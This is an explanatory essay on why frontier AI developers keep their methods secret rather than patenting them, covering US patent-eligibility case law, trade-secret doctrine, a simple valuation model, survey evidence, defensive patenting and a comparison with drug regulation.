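# Secrecy, patents and trust in frontier AI development

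## Patents, trade secrets and oversight: the basic ideas

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. They develop methods that rivals would like to copy, and they make findings about what the models can do, some of which bear on public safety. Developers mostly keep their methods secret, although they could patent and publish some of them. People outside the companies mostly rely on trust, although a government could in principle inspect the companies and give them orders. These two practices determine who gets to know about the methods and findings.

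A patent gives an inventor the right to exclude others from using an invention for up to 20 years from filing, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Oversight is the power of someone outside a company to learn what the company does, judge it and make the company change its conduct. Trust means relying on someone's word or conduct without being able to check it.

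Secrecy makes oversight harder because nobody can judge what they can't learn, but public disclosure and oversight can each exist without the other. A company could patent all its methods and still not be subject to any regulator. A regulator could also inspect a company that has published nothing, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

### The patent bargain

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) describes a patent as the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. A US patent does not give the inventor permission to use the invention, has no force in other countries, and lapses if the owner stops paying maintenance fees. An applicant has to meet four main requirements to get one.

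To be eligible for a patent, an invention must be a process, a machine, a manufactured article, a composition of matter, or an improvement to one of these. Abstract ideas are not eligible, which complicates patenting AI because a model is mathematics running on a computer. American courts apply a two-step test from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), asking whether the patent claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an inventive concept that makes it more than that idea. In April 2025 a federal appeals court applied the test to machine learning in a dispute between Recentive Analytics and Fox. The court held that a patent on using generic machine learning in a particular setting fails unless it claims a specific way of improving the machine learning itself, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s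 Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to take the case that December.

Improvements to the model itself have fared better. Mondaq's *USPTO Reaffirms Patent Eligibility for AI Innovations* explains that Google DeepMind had applied for a patent on training a model on new tasks without "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of abilities it had learned earlier. A review panel at the patent office found the method eligible in September 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*. Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, then told examiners to treat the decision as precedent, but warned that a bare assertion of an improvement is not enough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) describes an office friendlier to AI inventions than it had been in years. But Kim's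 memo is an instruction to examiners, and courts can still take a stricter view of the resulting patents.

The invention must also be new, and an inventor's own earlier sales can disqualify it. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, discusses the case of Celanese, a chemical company that sold products made by a secret process for more than a year before seeking patents on the process. In August 2024 the appeals court held that the sales barred the patents. A developer that sells access to a model for years before trying to patent its training method could face the same objection, so choosing secrecy first may be hard to reverse.

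A new invention still cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. This requirement is separate from eligibility. In *Desjardins*, the panel found the method eligible but left a rejection for obviousness in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI*.

The last requirement is a description of the invention, which the inventor provides in return for the patent. Under U.S. Code's *§ 112. Specification*, an applicant must describe the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", so that any person skilled in the field can make and use it, and must set out the best way the inventor knows to carry it out. The purpose, according to USPTO's *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications*, is to let the public use the invention once the patent expires. Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, a note by a firm of patent attorneys, reports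 that for AI inventions the European Patent Office expects applicants to disclose mathematical methods and training datasets in enough detail for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention.

The USPTO publishes most applications about 18 months after filing, while the average wait for a patent is 20 months, according to JIPEL. So an applicant's method may become public before she learns whether she will get a patent.

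### What makes a trade secret

Information is a trade secret if it meets a legal test, and no office has to grant it that status. The owner usually finds out whether it meets the test only when a dispute reaches court. The federal definition, in U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all forms of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must derive independent economic value from not being generally known to, or readily ascertainable through proper means by, another person who could profit from it.

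Until 2016, the statute measured secrecy against "the public" rather than "another person". Sprankling notes in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that the relevant group is now usually competitors. A training technique that every frontier developer already knows is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

The threshold for trade secret protection is otherwise low. Sprankling cites a standard that requires the information to give only a "more than trivial" advantage. According to JIPEL, courts also do not demand an "impenetrable fortress" of security. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, treats non-disclosure agreements with employees and contractors as essential. A company that reveals information without such an agreement or other reasonable precautions generally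 loses protection or never gets it.

Trade secret misappropriation takes two main forms. One is acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means (theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, or breach of a duty of secrecy). The other is disclosing or using a secret without consent after acquiring it that way or under a duty to keep it secret. An engineer who takes a training recipe to a new employer commits misappropriation, and so does the employer who uses it with reason to know where it came from. Some thefts are also federal crimes, including those meant to benefit a foreign power (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, 2024).

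A rival does nothing wrong by arriving at the same recipe through its own experiments, or by buying a product and working backwards to find out how it was made. The statute expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from its definition of improper means, and ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017) adds that every state's trade-secret law permits reverse engineering.

The clearest account of the reasons is in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), a Supreme Court decision that WIPO reproduces in its collection of judgments. In 1949, Harshaw Chemical began research into growing synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one 17 inches across. Former employees formed or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had grown its own 17-inch crystal by the following April. A trial court barred them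 from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 secrets that Harshaw claimed. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could protect such secrets, given that federal patent law offers protection only in exchange for publication.

The Court decided that states could protect trade secrets, largely because the protection is weak. Chief Justice Burger wrote that patent law works as a barrier and trade-secret law "relatively as a sieve". If a trade secret's owner could also stop independent inventors, secrecy would amount to a patent with no disclosure and no expiry date, and hardly anyone would choose the patent system Congress designed. The wrong in the case was a breach of confidence, which an independent inventor does not commit. The Court also expected others, including universities, to soon rediscover most of what a company hid. That expectation is less reassuring when rediscovery requires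 a frontier training run, which few universities can afford.

Burger thought the possibility that anyone with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy was "remote indeed." If there were a substantial risk of that, he wrote, the state's law could not stand. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but did not believe the prediction. He pointed out that an inventor who means to use the invention himself may well prefer protection of unlimited duration. That description fits a company that runs its models on its own computers fairly well. IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) likewise defends the outcome but calls the main reasoning flawed.

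| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Up to 20 years from filing | No limit while the information stays secret |
| Cost | Application, examination and maintenance fees, country by country | No application; continuing cost of security and contracts |
| Disclosure | Enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention | None to the public |
| What defeats it | Ineligible subject matter, lack of novelty, obviousness, a poor description | Careless handling or general knowledge among rivals; independent discovery and reverse engineering end the owner's exclusivity |

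### What a frontier developer has to protect

*Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists model weights, training datasets and protocols, and system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before the user types anything) among a generative AI company's "crown jewels". For a frontier developer, the list should also include the architecture (the layout of the network), evaluation results and the company's plans. Secrecy can cover all of these. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, says that trade-secret law can protect algorithms, weight values and the choice of training data where patents may be unsuitable or unavailable.

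Patents are best suited to training methods and architectures, but the developer still needs a specific technical improvement, as in *Desjardins*, and a human inventor. Sprankling notes that an invention made by AI is unpatentable unless a person contributed significantly to it, so a training method that a model devised largely by itself would not qualify.

Model weights are a poor fit for patents. They are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, so they are perhaps the most valuable thing to steal. According to Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), a trained model is not a patentable invention without some further technical effect. A patent on the training method would at most cover the process that produced the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may lack the human authorship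 copyright requires, so copyright may not help much either.

The rest of what developers keep secret is even further from being patentable. A developer might patent a technique for preparing data or a device for running tests, but not a collection of text, a test score or a release date, because none of these is a process or a machine. Replacing secrecy with patents would therefore not have made evaluation results public. In *Kewanee* the Court could not see what the public would gain from reading a company's customer lists, and it was surely right about that. But the public has an obvious interest in a finding that a model can help someone build a weapon, and that finding is just as unpatentable.

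### Four audiences for disclosure

Anyone can read a published patent, but the owner of a trade secret can choose whom to tell. Disclosure in confidence does not end the secrecy, a point for which the Court in *Kewanee* cited a ruling from the 1880s. A developer's possible audiences include the public, rivals, a government that receives information in confidence, and an evaluator whom the developer hires. Whatever reaches the public also reaches rivals, but a contract can bind an evaluator to silence, and Justice Marshall pointed to federal statutes that specifically protect trade secrets given to agencies. Trade secrecy is therefore a weaker reason for withholding information from a regulator than it may seem, at least where such protection applies and officials can keep the information safe.

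Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the model does worryingly well. The result consists of the verdict, the scores, the questions with the model's answers, the technique the testers used to draw out the ability, and whatever in the training produced that ability.

The public can use the verdict and an account of the precautions, but has little use for the model's answers, which would mainly help someone who wants the weapon. Government specialists may need the answers to judge whether the instructions would work, and the planned release date so they can prepare. An evaluator needs the model and the test procedure to repeat the test, but not the company's business plans. Rivals might benefit from knowing that models of this kind have reached this ability, so that they test their own, and the company can tell them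 this without revealing the training method.

The reasons for withholding also differ from part to part. The answers are dangerous, whatever their commercial value. The training method is valuable to competitors, and trade-secret law protects that kind of value. The bare verdict is a harder case. Disclosing it may embarrass the company and delay a sale, but a competitor would learn little from it about how to build anything, and it is doubtful that embarrassment alone counts as the "independent economic value" the statute requires.

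Disclosing information to an audience is also not enough to give it oversight. An evaluator can assess what it learns but can't make the client act on its findings. Members of the public who see only a verdict must trust whoever ran the test. A government can order the company to change course only where a law gives it that power.

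## Why a frontier developer chooses secrecy over patents

A frontier developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model can apply for a patent on it or keep it secret. The patent's value depends on whether it would survive in court, whether the developer could show that a rival was using the method, and whether the method would still matter when the patent was granted. The developer must also consider what rivals would learn from reading the patent. For a training method, most of these factors favour secrecy, though by less than one might expect.

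### Whether the patent would hold

The US patent office must approve a patent on an AI method, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, may later review it. Kiklis (2026) writes in *USPTO-Fed. Circ. Split Complicates Machine Learning Patents* that each gives "a completely different answer" on whether machine learning is eligible for a patent.

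The office's view rests on *Ex parte Desjardins*, the Google DeepMind case about catastrophic forgetting. The method at issue trains a model on a new task while taking account of how important each weight was to an earlier task. The examiner had objected only that this was obvious. In March 2025 the office's appeal board agreed and added the objection that Google was trying to patent a mathematical algorithm. The board refused to reconsider in July, citing the Federal Circuit's decision in *Recentive*, according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025). Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, notes that the application listed concrete advantages, including lower storage needs and a simpler system.

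A senior panel reversed the board on eligibility in September. USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025) summarises the reasoning. The panel relied on *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), in which the Federal Circuit observed that many advances in computing consist of "logical structures and processes" rather than physical features. The panel added that the tests for novelty, obviousness and description are the proper tools for limiting the scope of patents. The obviousness rejection remained, so the leading authority for patenting AI methods came from an application that had not yet produced a patent. The appeal board has since reversed an eligibility rejection of AI-based business-method claims, as Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* reports.

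The Federal Circuit has been stricter. The patents in *Recentive* covered using machine learning to schedule events and draw up television network maps, and the court refused to treat the speed and efficiency of ordinary machine learning as a technical advance. Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) describes two later decisions. In March 2026, Columbia University defended its malware-detection patents by citing improvements that the patents described but that the relevant claims (the numbered sentences defining what the owner controls) did not require. The court held the claims abstract and sent the case back for the second step of the *Alice* test. In July it ruled against Dental Monitoring, whose claims required training on more than 1,000 images of dental arches, because it thought that training on a particular kind of data is an ordinary part of machine learning. That decision is nonprecedential,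 so it doesn't bind later panels, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Finds AI-Based Dental Monitoring Patent Claims Ineligible Under Section 101*. The court also held in *In re McFadden* that improving abstract calculations on a standard computer is still abstract "without more", according to Mondaq's *USPTO And Federal Circuit Decisions Reveal Patent Eligibility Parameters For AI Use*.

All of these cases concerned software applied to a particular job, not a better way of training models in general, which is what a frontier developer would want to patent and what *Desjardins* favours. Such a patent might well survive, but the court's approach can limit the protection that even a valid patent gives. Columbia lost the first step because its claims left out the improvement, so applicants now have reason to write the improvement into the claim in detail, and a rival can more easily avoid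 a detailed claim by doing something slightly different.

The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement but has shown little interest in doing so. In November 2026 it denied two more petitions about the patent eligibility of computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

European law has a similar effect, though the rule is different. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", so an applicant has to tie the mathematics to a technical purpose. The European Patent Office also requires the reproducible detail about mathematical methods and training data described earlier. That requirement probably matters more to a frontier developer, because training data is one of the things the developer most wants to hide.

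### Proof, delay and publication

Even if the patent is valid, infringement can be hard to detect. A rival trains its models inside its own data centre, and the training procedure normally can't be identified from the finished model. The patent owner may notice that the rival's costs have fallen, but many improvements could explain that. Barnes & Thornburg raise the same difficulty about *Desjardins*, and suggest that problems of evidence may matter as much as disputes over eligibility.

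A training method is a process, and infringement of process patents has long been hard to detect. A company can buy a competitor's product and take it apart, but it can't visit the competitor's factory. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) quotes a chemical company researcher as saying that if a process is "difficult to police, we'll take a second look before patenting."

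A patent owner can't sue anyone for infringement until the patent issues, which takes about 20 months on average. AI methods age quickly, so by then the method may have become standard practice, or a better one may have replaced it.

Publication gives rivals enough detail to reproduce the method. They may copy it where they think nobody will find out, use it freely in countries where the developer has no patent, or look for a variant that the claims don't cover, which is legal everywhere. Cohen and colleagues point out that such variants make disclosure more damaging, because the patent then reveals the idea without keeping rivals from using it.

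### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a method earns its owner *p* a year at first. Three things shrink the value of future income. The discount rate *r* reflects the fact that money later is worth less than money now. The rate of obsolescence *d* is how fast the method loses its usefulness. The rate of leakage or rediscovery *k* is how fast the owner loses exclusivity, through theft, departing staff or a rival's own research. If all three rates stay constant, income at time *t* has a present value of *p* × e^(−(r+d+k)t), and adding this up over all future time gives the value of the secret:

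**Secret = p / (r + d + k)**

A patent applicant earns the same income stream, but only until the application is published at 18 months. In the model, rivals can use the method as soon as it is published. The income resumes when the patent issues, at time *g*, and continues until the patent expires 20 years after filing. The owner receives this later income only with probability *q*, the chance that the patent holds and infringement is provable. Leakage does not reduce it, because a patent excludes even people who know how the invention works.

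**Patent = [p / (r+d+k)] × [1 − e^(−1.5(r+d+k))] + [q·p / (r+d)] × [e^(−(r+d)g) − e^(−20(r+d))]**

The table shows two cases, both with *p* = 100, *r* = 0.1 and *g* = 2.2 years. The numbers are assumptions chosen to be plausible, not measurements.

| | AI training method | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence, *d* | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Leakage or rediscovery, *k* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance the patent works, *q* | 0.15 | 0.76 |
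| **Value if kept secret** | **77** | **87** |
| Patent: income before publication | 66 | 71 |
| Patent: income after grant | 3 | 339 |
| **Value if patented** | **69** | **410** |

With *d* at 0.7, the AI method loses half its usefulness in about a year. The drug takes about 14 years, but its *k* is higher because a chemist can analyse it once it is on sale. A *q* of 0.15 is plausible because a patent owner has to win on eligibility, on every other ground of validity, and on proof of infringement. If these are independent and the owner has a 53% chance on each, the chance of winning all three is about 0.15.

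The drug company gains a great deal from the patent and would gain even from a poor one, since it breaks even at a *q* of about 0.035. The AI developer would need a *q* of about 0.51 to break even. It loses 11 by publishing and gets back only 3. The loss is this large because the method had a fair chance of still being secret after 18 months.

The AI result is narrow and depends on both *q* and *d*. If the AI patent were as reliable as the drug patent and nothing else changed, the patent would be worth 82 and the secret 77. If the method aged as slowly as the drug but the patent stayed unreliable, the patent would be worth 163 and the secret 154. With both changes, the patent would be worth about 435 and the secret still 154. So anyone who thinks a core training method stays useful for a decade, or that courts would readily uphold and enforce such patents, should expect developers to patent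 more than they do.

A company that keeps secrets well has more to lose by publishing them, so cutting the leakage rate *k* to 0.2 widens secrecy's lead over patenting to 100 against 81. If secrets leak fast enough, the company loses little by publishing and patenting becomes the better choice, though both options are then worth less. This happens once *k* rises just above 1, which means that a secret lasts about 11 months on average. The measured rates, given later, bear on whether real AI secrets last longer than that.

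Faster examination would barely raise the value of the AI patent. Replacing the assumed wait of 2.2 years (about 26 months) with the 20-month average raises the value only from 69 to 71, and granting the patent on the day of publication would add less than 1 more. Examining AI applications faster is therefore unlikely to persuade developers to disclose these methods.

The model leaves out several things. It ignores the time rivals need to absorb a published method, which makes patenting look slightly worse than it is, and it ignores fees and lawsuits, which makes patenting look better than it is. It assumes that the owner loses all income once a single rival rediscovers the method, although the owner would still have an advantage over everyone else. A rival that rediscovers the method might also patent it, which *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?* (Levine and Sichelman, 2018) lists among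 the reasons for not relying on secrecy, though that rival would also have trouble proving what happens in the developer's data centre. Perhaps the largest omission is that companies often want patents as part of a large collection, while the model values one patent by itself.

### What companies told researchers

Companies in most industries relied more on secrecy than on patents long before frontier models existed. Cohen and colleagues ran the best-known survey on this, the Carnegie Mellon survey, in 1994. They sampled 3,240 research laboratories belonging to US manufacturers and received 1,478 replies, a response rate of 46%, or 54% excluding laboratories that should not have been in the sample. Managers estimated the percentage of their recent innovations for which each means of protection had been effective. The figures below are rounded averages of those estimates. "Lead time" means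 getting to market first.

| | Secrecy | Patents | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries, products | 51 | 35 | 53 |
| All industries, processes | 51 | 23 | 38 |
| Drugs, products | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| Drugs, processes | 68 | 36 | 36 |
| Semiconductors, products | 60 | 27 | 53 |
| Semiconductors, processes | 58 | 23 | 48 |

The gap between secrecy and patents is much wider for processes, which fits the point about closed factories. Managers most often said they had not patented their most recent unpatented invention because others could easily and legally invent around a patent. When they had to name the single most important reason, about as many chose disclosure as chose inventing around.

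Managers rated secrecy slightly above patents even for drug products, which seems to conflict with the model, where a drug patent was worth nearly five times as much as a secret. But the survey counted innovations without weighting them by value, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the tenth of a firm's innovations that patents protect could account for 90% of the value. Among firms with sales of at least half a billion dollars, managers rated patents highest for drugs. The model's drug example also covers only one kind of innovation, a molecule that customers can buy and analyse, and a drug company has many others.

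The 1994 survey is too old to provide much evidence about software, and it covered only manufacturers. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used data from 2008 to 2015 from a Census Bureau survey sent to more than 40,000 firms a year in all sectors. About two-thirds of the surveyed firms said that ordinary patents were not important to them, and on average firms rated patents below trade secrets. The paper also reports that fewer than 2% of US companies held patents, but that these companies accounted for more than 90% of the country's research and development spending. The largest firms in the survey rated patents about three times as important as the smallest did.

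Levine and Sichelman study companies closer to AI, using a 2008 survey of US software, biotechnology, medical device and computer hardware companies that were no more than ten years old. The survey went to more than 15,000 companies. About 12% responded, but only 9% did in the main group of software companies. Respondents and non-respondents were broadly similar in age and size, though software companies with more patents and revenue may have been more likely to reply.

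Software startups rated secrecy above patents, but copyright above secrecy. They rated being first to market well above both secrecy and patents. Only 29% cited adequate trade secrecy as a reason for not patenting their latest unpatented innovation, compared with 45% to 48% in the other industries. Levine and Sichelman attribute the lower software figure to how easily a competitor can study a program or convert it back into readable code.

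A frontier model that customers reach only over the internet has less of this weakness. Customers send questions and get answers, but they never hold the program. They can learn something from the answers, but the training method stays inside the company, as a chemical process does. The figures for manufacturing processes may therefore be a better guide to frontier developers than those for software startups in 2008, although this is an argument by analogy and no survey has tested it on frontier developers.

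A company can use both patents and secrecy by patenting one part of an invention and hiding another. In the startup data, companies with 100 to 200 patents gave secrecy an average importance of 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.47 for companies with no patents. The number of patents a developer holds is therefore a poor measure of how open it is.

### Why large companies patent AI anyway

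If secrecy is the better choice, the large number of AI patents needs explaining. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) found that Microsoft held the most US machine-learning patents granted from 2000 to 2015, and lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent among the other prolific owners. Many of these companies also published their research and gave away software. Google, Amazon and Facebook had signed a Supreme Court brief in *Alice* that called abstract software patents "a plague on computer-related industries."

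Calvin and Leung's explanation is defensive patenting, which means collecting patents so as to be able to sue back. A company with many patents is dangerous to sue, because its products and its opponent's probably infringe many of each other's patents. In 2013 Suzanne Michel, a Google patent lawyer, called the arrangement "mutually assured destruction" and said that a company can't simply opt out. Companies had seen in the smartphone disputes how expensive patent fights could be. According to Calvin and Leung, Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation in 2011 than on research and development, and Google paid $12 billion that year for Motorola, which market analysts believed it wanted mainly for the patents.

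Deterring lawsuits with a large patent collection is expensive. At 2020 rates, a large US company paid $12,600 in renewal fees to keep one patent in force for its full life. Calvin and Leung put Google's collection at more than 50,000 active patents, with upkeep in the tens of millions of dollars. But a company doesn't have to patent its best secrets to get this protection. The patents useful in a countersuit are those the other side visibly infringes, and they can cover phones, search, online shopping or anything else it sells.

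Patents were also more attractive when AI companies routinely published their research. A company that has already decided to present a method at a conference gives up the value of secrecy whether or not it patents the method. In the model, the AI patent then only needs to be worth more than its fees. The 3 it earns after grant would not make up for a loss of 11, but it is a small gain when secrecy is already lost, and the patent's defensive value adds to it. It therefore made sense for a company to publish and patent the same method, and once it stopped publishing, it lost much of its reason to patent.

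Among today's frontier developers, Google is the clearest case of holding AI patents for defense. Spokespeople for Google and DeepMind said in 2018 that they held their AI patents "defensively, not with the intent to start fights with others." Google also pledged to let other companies use a pool of its patents as long as they did not sue it over patents. The pledge restrained Google, but it also gave other companies a reason not to sue, so it served the same purpose as the patents. In 2025, Google was still pursuing the *Desjardins* application through two rounds at the appeal board, which suggests that it continues to value such patents. Facebook and IBM, when asked about their own AI patents, made no comparable promise.

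### How two forecasts from 2020 turned out

Calvin and Leung offer three scenarios for AI patents as illustrations, not predictions. One, an expansion of patent pools, concerns sharing and so relates to what the public could have learned from patents. The other two directly concern secrecy.

In "open research continues", the threat of countersuits keeps the peace, and companies go on publishing because good researchers want to work where they can share their results. There was decent evidence for this in 2020. Apple, famous for its secrecy, had started publishing machine-learning research in 2017 after its reticence made recruiting harder. Companies that rented out computing power gave away AI software to attract paying customers. Calvin and Leung also thought that *Alice* had made AI patents less threatening, and cited a report that the office at first rejected more than 90% of AI-related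 applications, against an overall rejection rate of 48%. (The comparison may flatter the point, since the 90% counts only initial rejections, which applicants can often overcome.)

In the "patent lawsuits and secrecy" scenario, the peace ends when one large company decides it has more to gain than to lose by suing, and others retaliate. Calvin and Leung suggest this company could be IBM, which has many AI patents and a struggling core business. Companies that only collect patents and make nothing could also start the lawsuits, because nobody can countersue them. Developers then stop publishing, partly because a paper describing a patented method could be used as evidence against its authors, and partly because a rival might use an early result to get a patent first, an argument Calvin and Leung take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

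Frontier developers became secretive about their methods, but a patent war does not seem to have caused this. The patent eligibility cases of 2025 and 2026 involved a scheduling-software company and a broadcaster, a university and a maker of security software, and two dental companies. None involved one frontier developer suing another. This is thin evidence, since a case can settle or be decided on something other than eligibility, but it fits better with the defensive peace having held than with its collapse.

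The calculation above suggests why developers could turn to secrecy before any lawsuits. Even with no fear of being sued, a developer deciding alone would keep a fast-ageing, undetectable method secret once it earned enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing. In 2020 those benefits, in recruits and cloud customers, may have been larger than the income from most individual methods. Calvin and Leung also reasonably left trade secrets out of their analysis, because information about them is hard to get. As a result, they looked for the cause of secrecy in patent disputes and gave little attention to the secrets' commercial value.

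Secrecy also offers some of the protection of a defensive patent. If rivals can't find out what happens inside a developer's data centre, neither can a company that wants to enforce a patent on a training method. A developer that reveals nothing about its training gives such companies very little evidence for a lawsuit, so it has less need for training patents of its own and another reason not to describe its methods publicly.

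## What patents would have told the public

If frontier developers had patented their training methods, anyone could now read how those methods work. But the public would still lack much of what it would want to know about a powerful model, because an inventor has to reveal only certain things to get a patent. The developers' choice of secrecy over patents therefore doesn't fully explain why the public knows so little about frontier AI.

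### What one AI patent contains

Most of today's large language models descend from the Transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, a US patent that Google obtained on the design, explain how to build it. The main idea is attention, which lets the network take account of other words in a sentence when it processes one of them. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query by the key of each word to measure how relevant that word is, divides the results by a scaling factor, and turns them into weights that add up to one, a step called softmax. The output is the weighted sum of the values. If Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each query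 and key, then:

**Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

The inventors also give formulas for representing word order and explain how the layers connect. A skilled engineer could probably build a working network from this description, but would learn much less about other matters.

| Subject | What the patent contains |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A full description, with formulas |
| Training method | "Conventional" training, with a few standard techniques as examples |
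| Training data | No named dataset |
| Scale | Symbols for the number of layers and attention heads, without values; nothing on computing power |
| Test results | A claim of state-of-the-art translation, without scores |
| Dangerous capabilities | Nothing |
| Google's own use | Nothing; only possible uses, from translation to predicting medical treatments |

The patent also incorporates two provisional applications from 2017, which may contain more detail.

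Google's researchers had already told the public more in a scientific paper. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) came out about three weeks after Google filed the first provisional application and about 17 months before the application would normally have become public. The paper reports a score of 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

Patent law did not require Google to include such scores. Ouellette (2012) explains in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* that an inventor can get a patent without building the invention or running an experiment on it. The inventor can't make substantive changes to the description after filing without changing the filing date, so the patent would not mention a dangerous capability that a developer discovered a year later. Inventors must also describe the best way of carrying out the invention, but since a 2011 reform, nobody can invalidate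 a granted patent because the inventor withheld it.

The description leaves out scale and data, so it fits a small translation program as well as a model thousands of times larger. Nobody could have used it to predict what the larger model would be able to do.

OpenAI's patents seem to be similar. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on an intellectual property blog, notes that a patent need not include a model's code and that OpenAI's describe architecture and training only broadly. One claim covers aligning a language model using "annotated data, labeled data, enriched data, or demonstration data". A reader learns almost nothing from this about what OpenAI trained on. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a vendor's analysis, concludes that the company patents products and not model architecture, pretraining or alignment methods. That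 seems too sweeping, since the claim IPKat quotes is about alignment. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI's patents cover little of what makes its models powerful.

The public loses information when developers don't patent. Outside researchers could look for weaknesses in a published method, and a company's patent applications give clues to what it was working on 18 months earlier. But researchers who can read about a patented method may not be free to try it. Calvin and Leung note that the EU exempts academic research from patent infringement and the US does not, so an American university that trained a model with a patented method could face a lawsuit.

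### Whether anyone learns from patents

The Supreme Court has often defended the patent bargain, but many legal scholars doubt that the public learns much from it. One complaint is about how patents are written. In *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), the Court itself remarked on drafters' skill at writing claims that "disclose as little useful information as possible". In *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, Chien also complains of legalese and vague language.

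Another complaint is that engineers avoid reading patents. A court can triple the damages against a company that wilfully infringes a patent. Ouellette reports that a company that learned of a relevant patent used to have to spend $20,000 to $100,000 on a lawyer's opinion to protect itself, which led many companies to tell their researchers not to read patents.

Critics also argue that inventors patent only what rivals could work out from the product or would soon invent themselves, so the public would have got the information anyway. Jeanne Fromer, who defends disclosure, replies that working it out takes time and money, and that information available somewhere is often not widely available. Ouellette considers this the critics' best argument, and it fits the Transformer, which Google sought to patent just before publishing it.

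Ouellette agrees that disclosure alone can't justify patents, but she disputes the claim that researchers learn nothing from them. Critics had often cited the 1994 survey of US manufacturers by Cohen and colleagues. She points out that 49.1% of the American managers in it rated patents moderately or very important as a source of information for a recent project, compared with 61.8% for publications. In Japan the figure for patents was 85.4%.

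She also ran her own survey, emailing 1,078 nanotechnology researchers in October 2010 and getting 211 usable replies, a response rate of about 20%. Of these, 64% had read at least part of someone else's patent for research. Among those who had looked for technical information, 60% found something useful, which is 30% of the whole sample. Some had found laboratory recipes that were missing from journal articles. One industrial researcher trusted patents more than papers, because academics leave out essential steps to keep competitors from catching up.

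Patent law is supposed to guarantee, roughly, that a researcher can recreate an invention from the patent alone, but only 38% of the patent readers thought that they or another researcher could do so. Several suspected that the inventors had left out details on purpose. Most of those who had never read a patent assumed they would find nothing useful in one, and others complained that patents come out too late for a fast-moving field.

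About three-quarters of the respondents were academics, and Ouellette expects her results to apply better to other hard sciences than to software. Her later study, *Who reads patents?* (Ouellette, 2017), found that biotechnology and chemistry researchers use patents as a technical source more than researchers in other fields do, which gives little reason to expect much from AI patents. It also found that few researchers avoid patents for legal reasons, which weakens the argument that engineers are afraid to read them.

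This dispute is about whether patents help people who build things, not whether they help officials decide if a model is safe to release. Even with a perfectly clear training recipe, an official would have to train the model, at the cost of a frontier training run, and then test it.

### Medicines as a test case

Drug companies rely heavily on patents and are closely regulated by governments, so medicines show what patents and regulation each contribute. A company usually applies for a patent on a promising molecule early, often before testing it in people. The patent gives the molecule's structure, a way to make it and the conditions it might treat, but it can't include results from later trials.

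Companies give those results to the authorities because the law requires it. In the United States, a company must submit its laboratory, animal and human studies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. The FDA can ask for more evidence, require warnings or refuse approval. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious side effects it learns about.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A trial in 2000 pointed to a heart problem, but the drug stayed on the market for four more years, so regulation did not work especially well here. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. No chemist could have found that risk by reading the patent.

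Patents and FDA approval can also operate without each other. Companies still need the FDA's approval to sell copies of a drug after its patent expires. A company can patent an ingredient for a dietary supplement, but generally doesn't need the FDA's approval to sell the supplement. Drug companies also keep parts of their manufacturing processes secret from competitors while describing them to the FDA in confidence, so a regulator can learn things that no patent contains.

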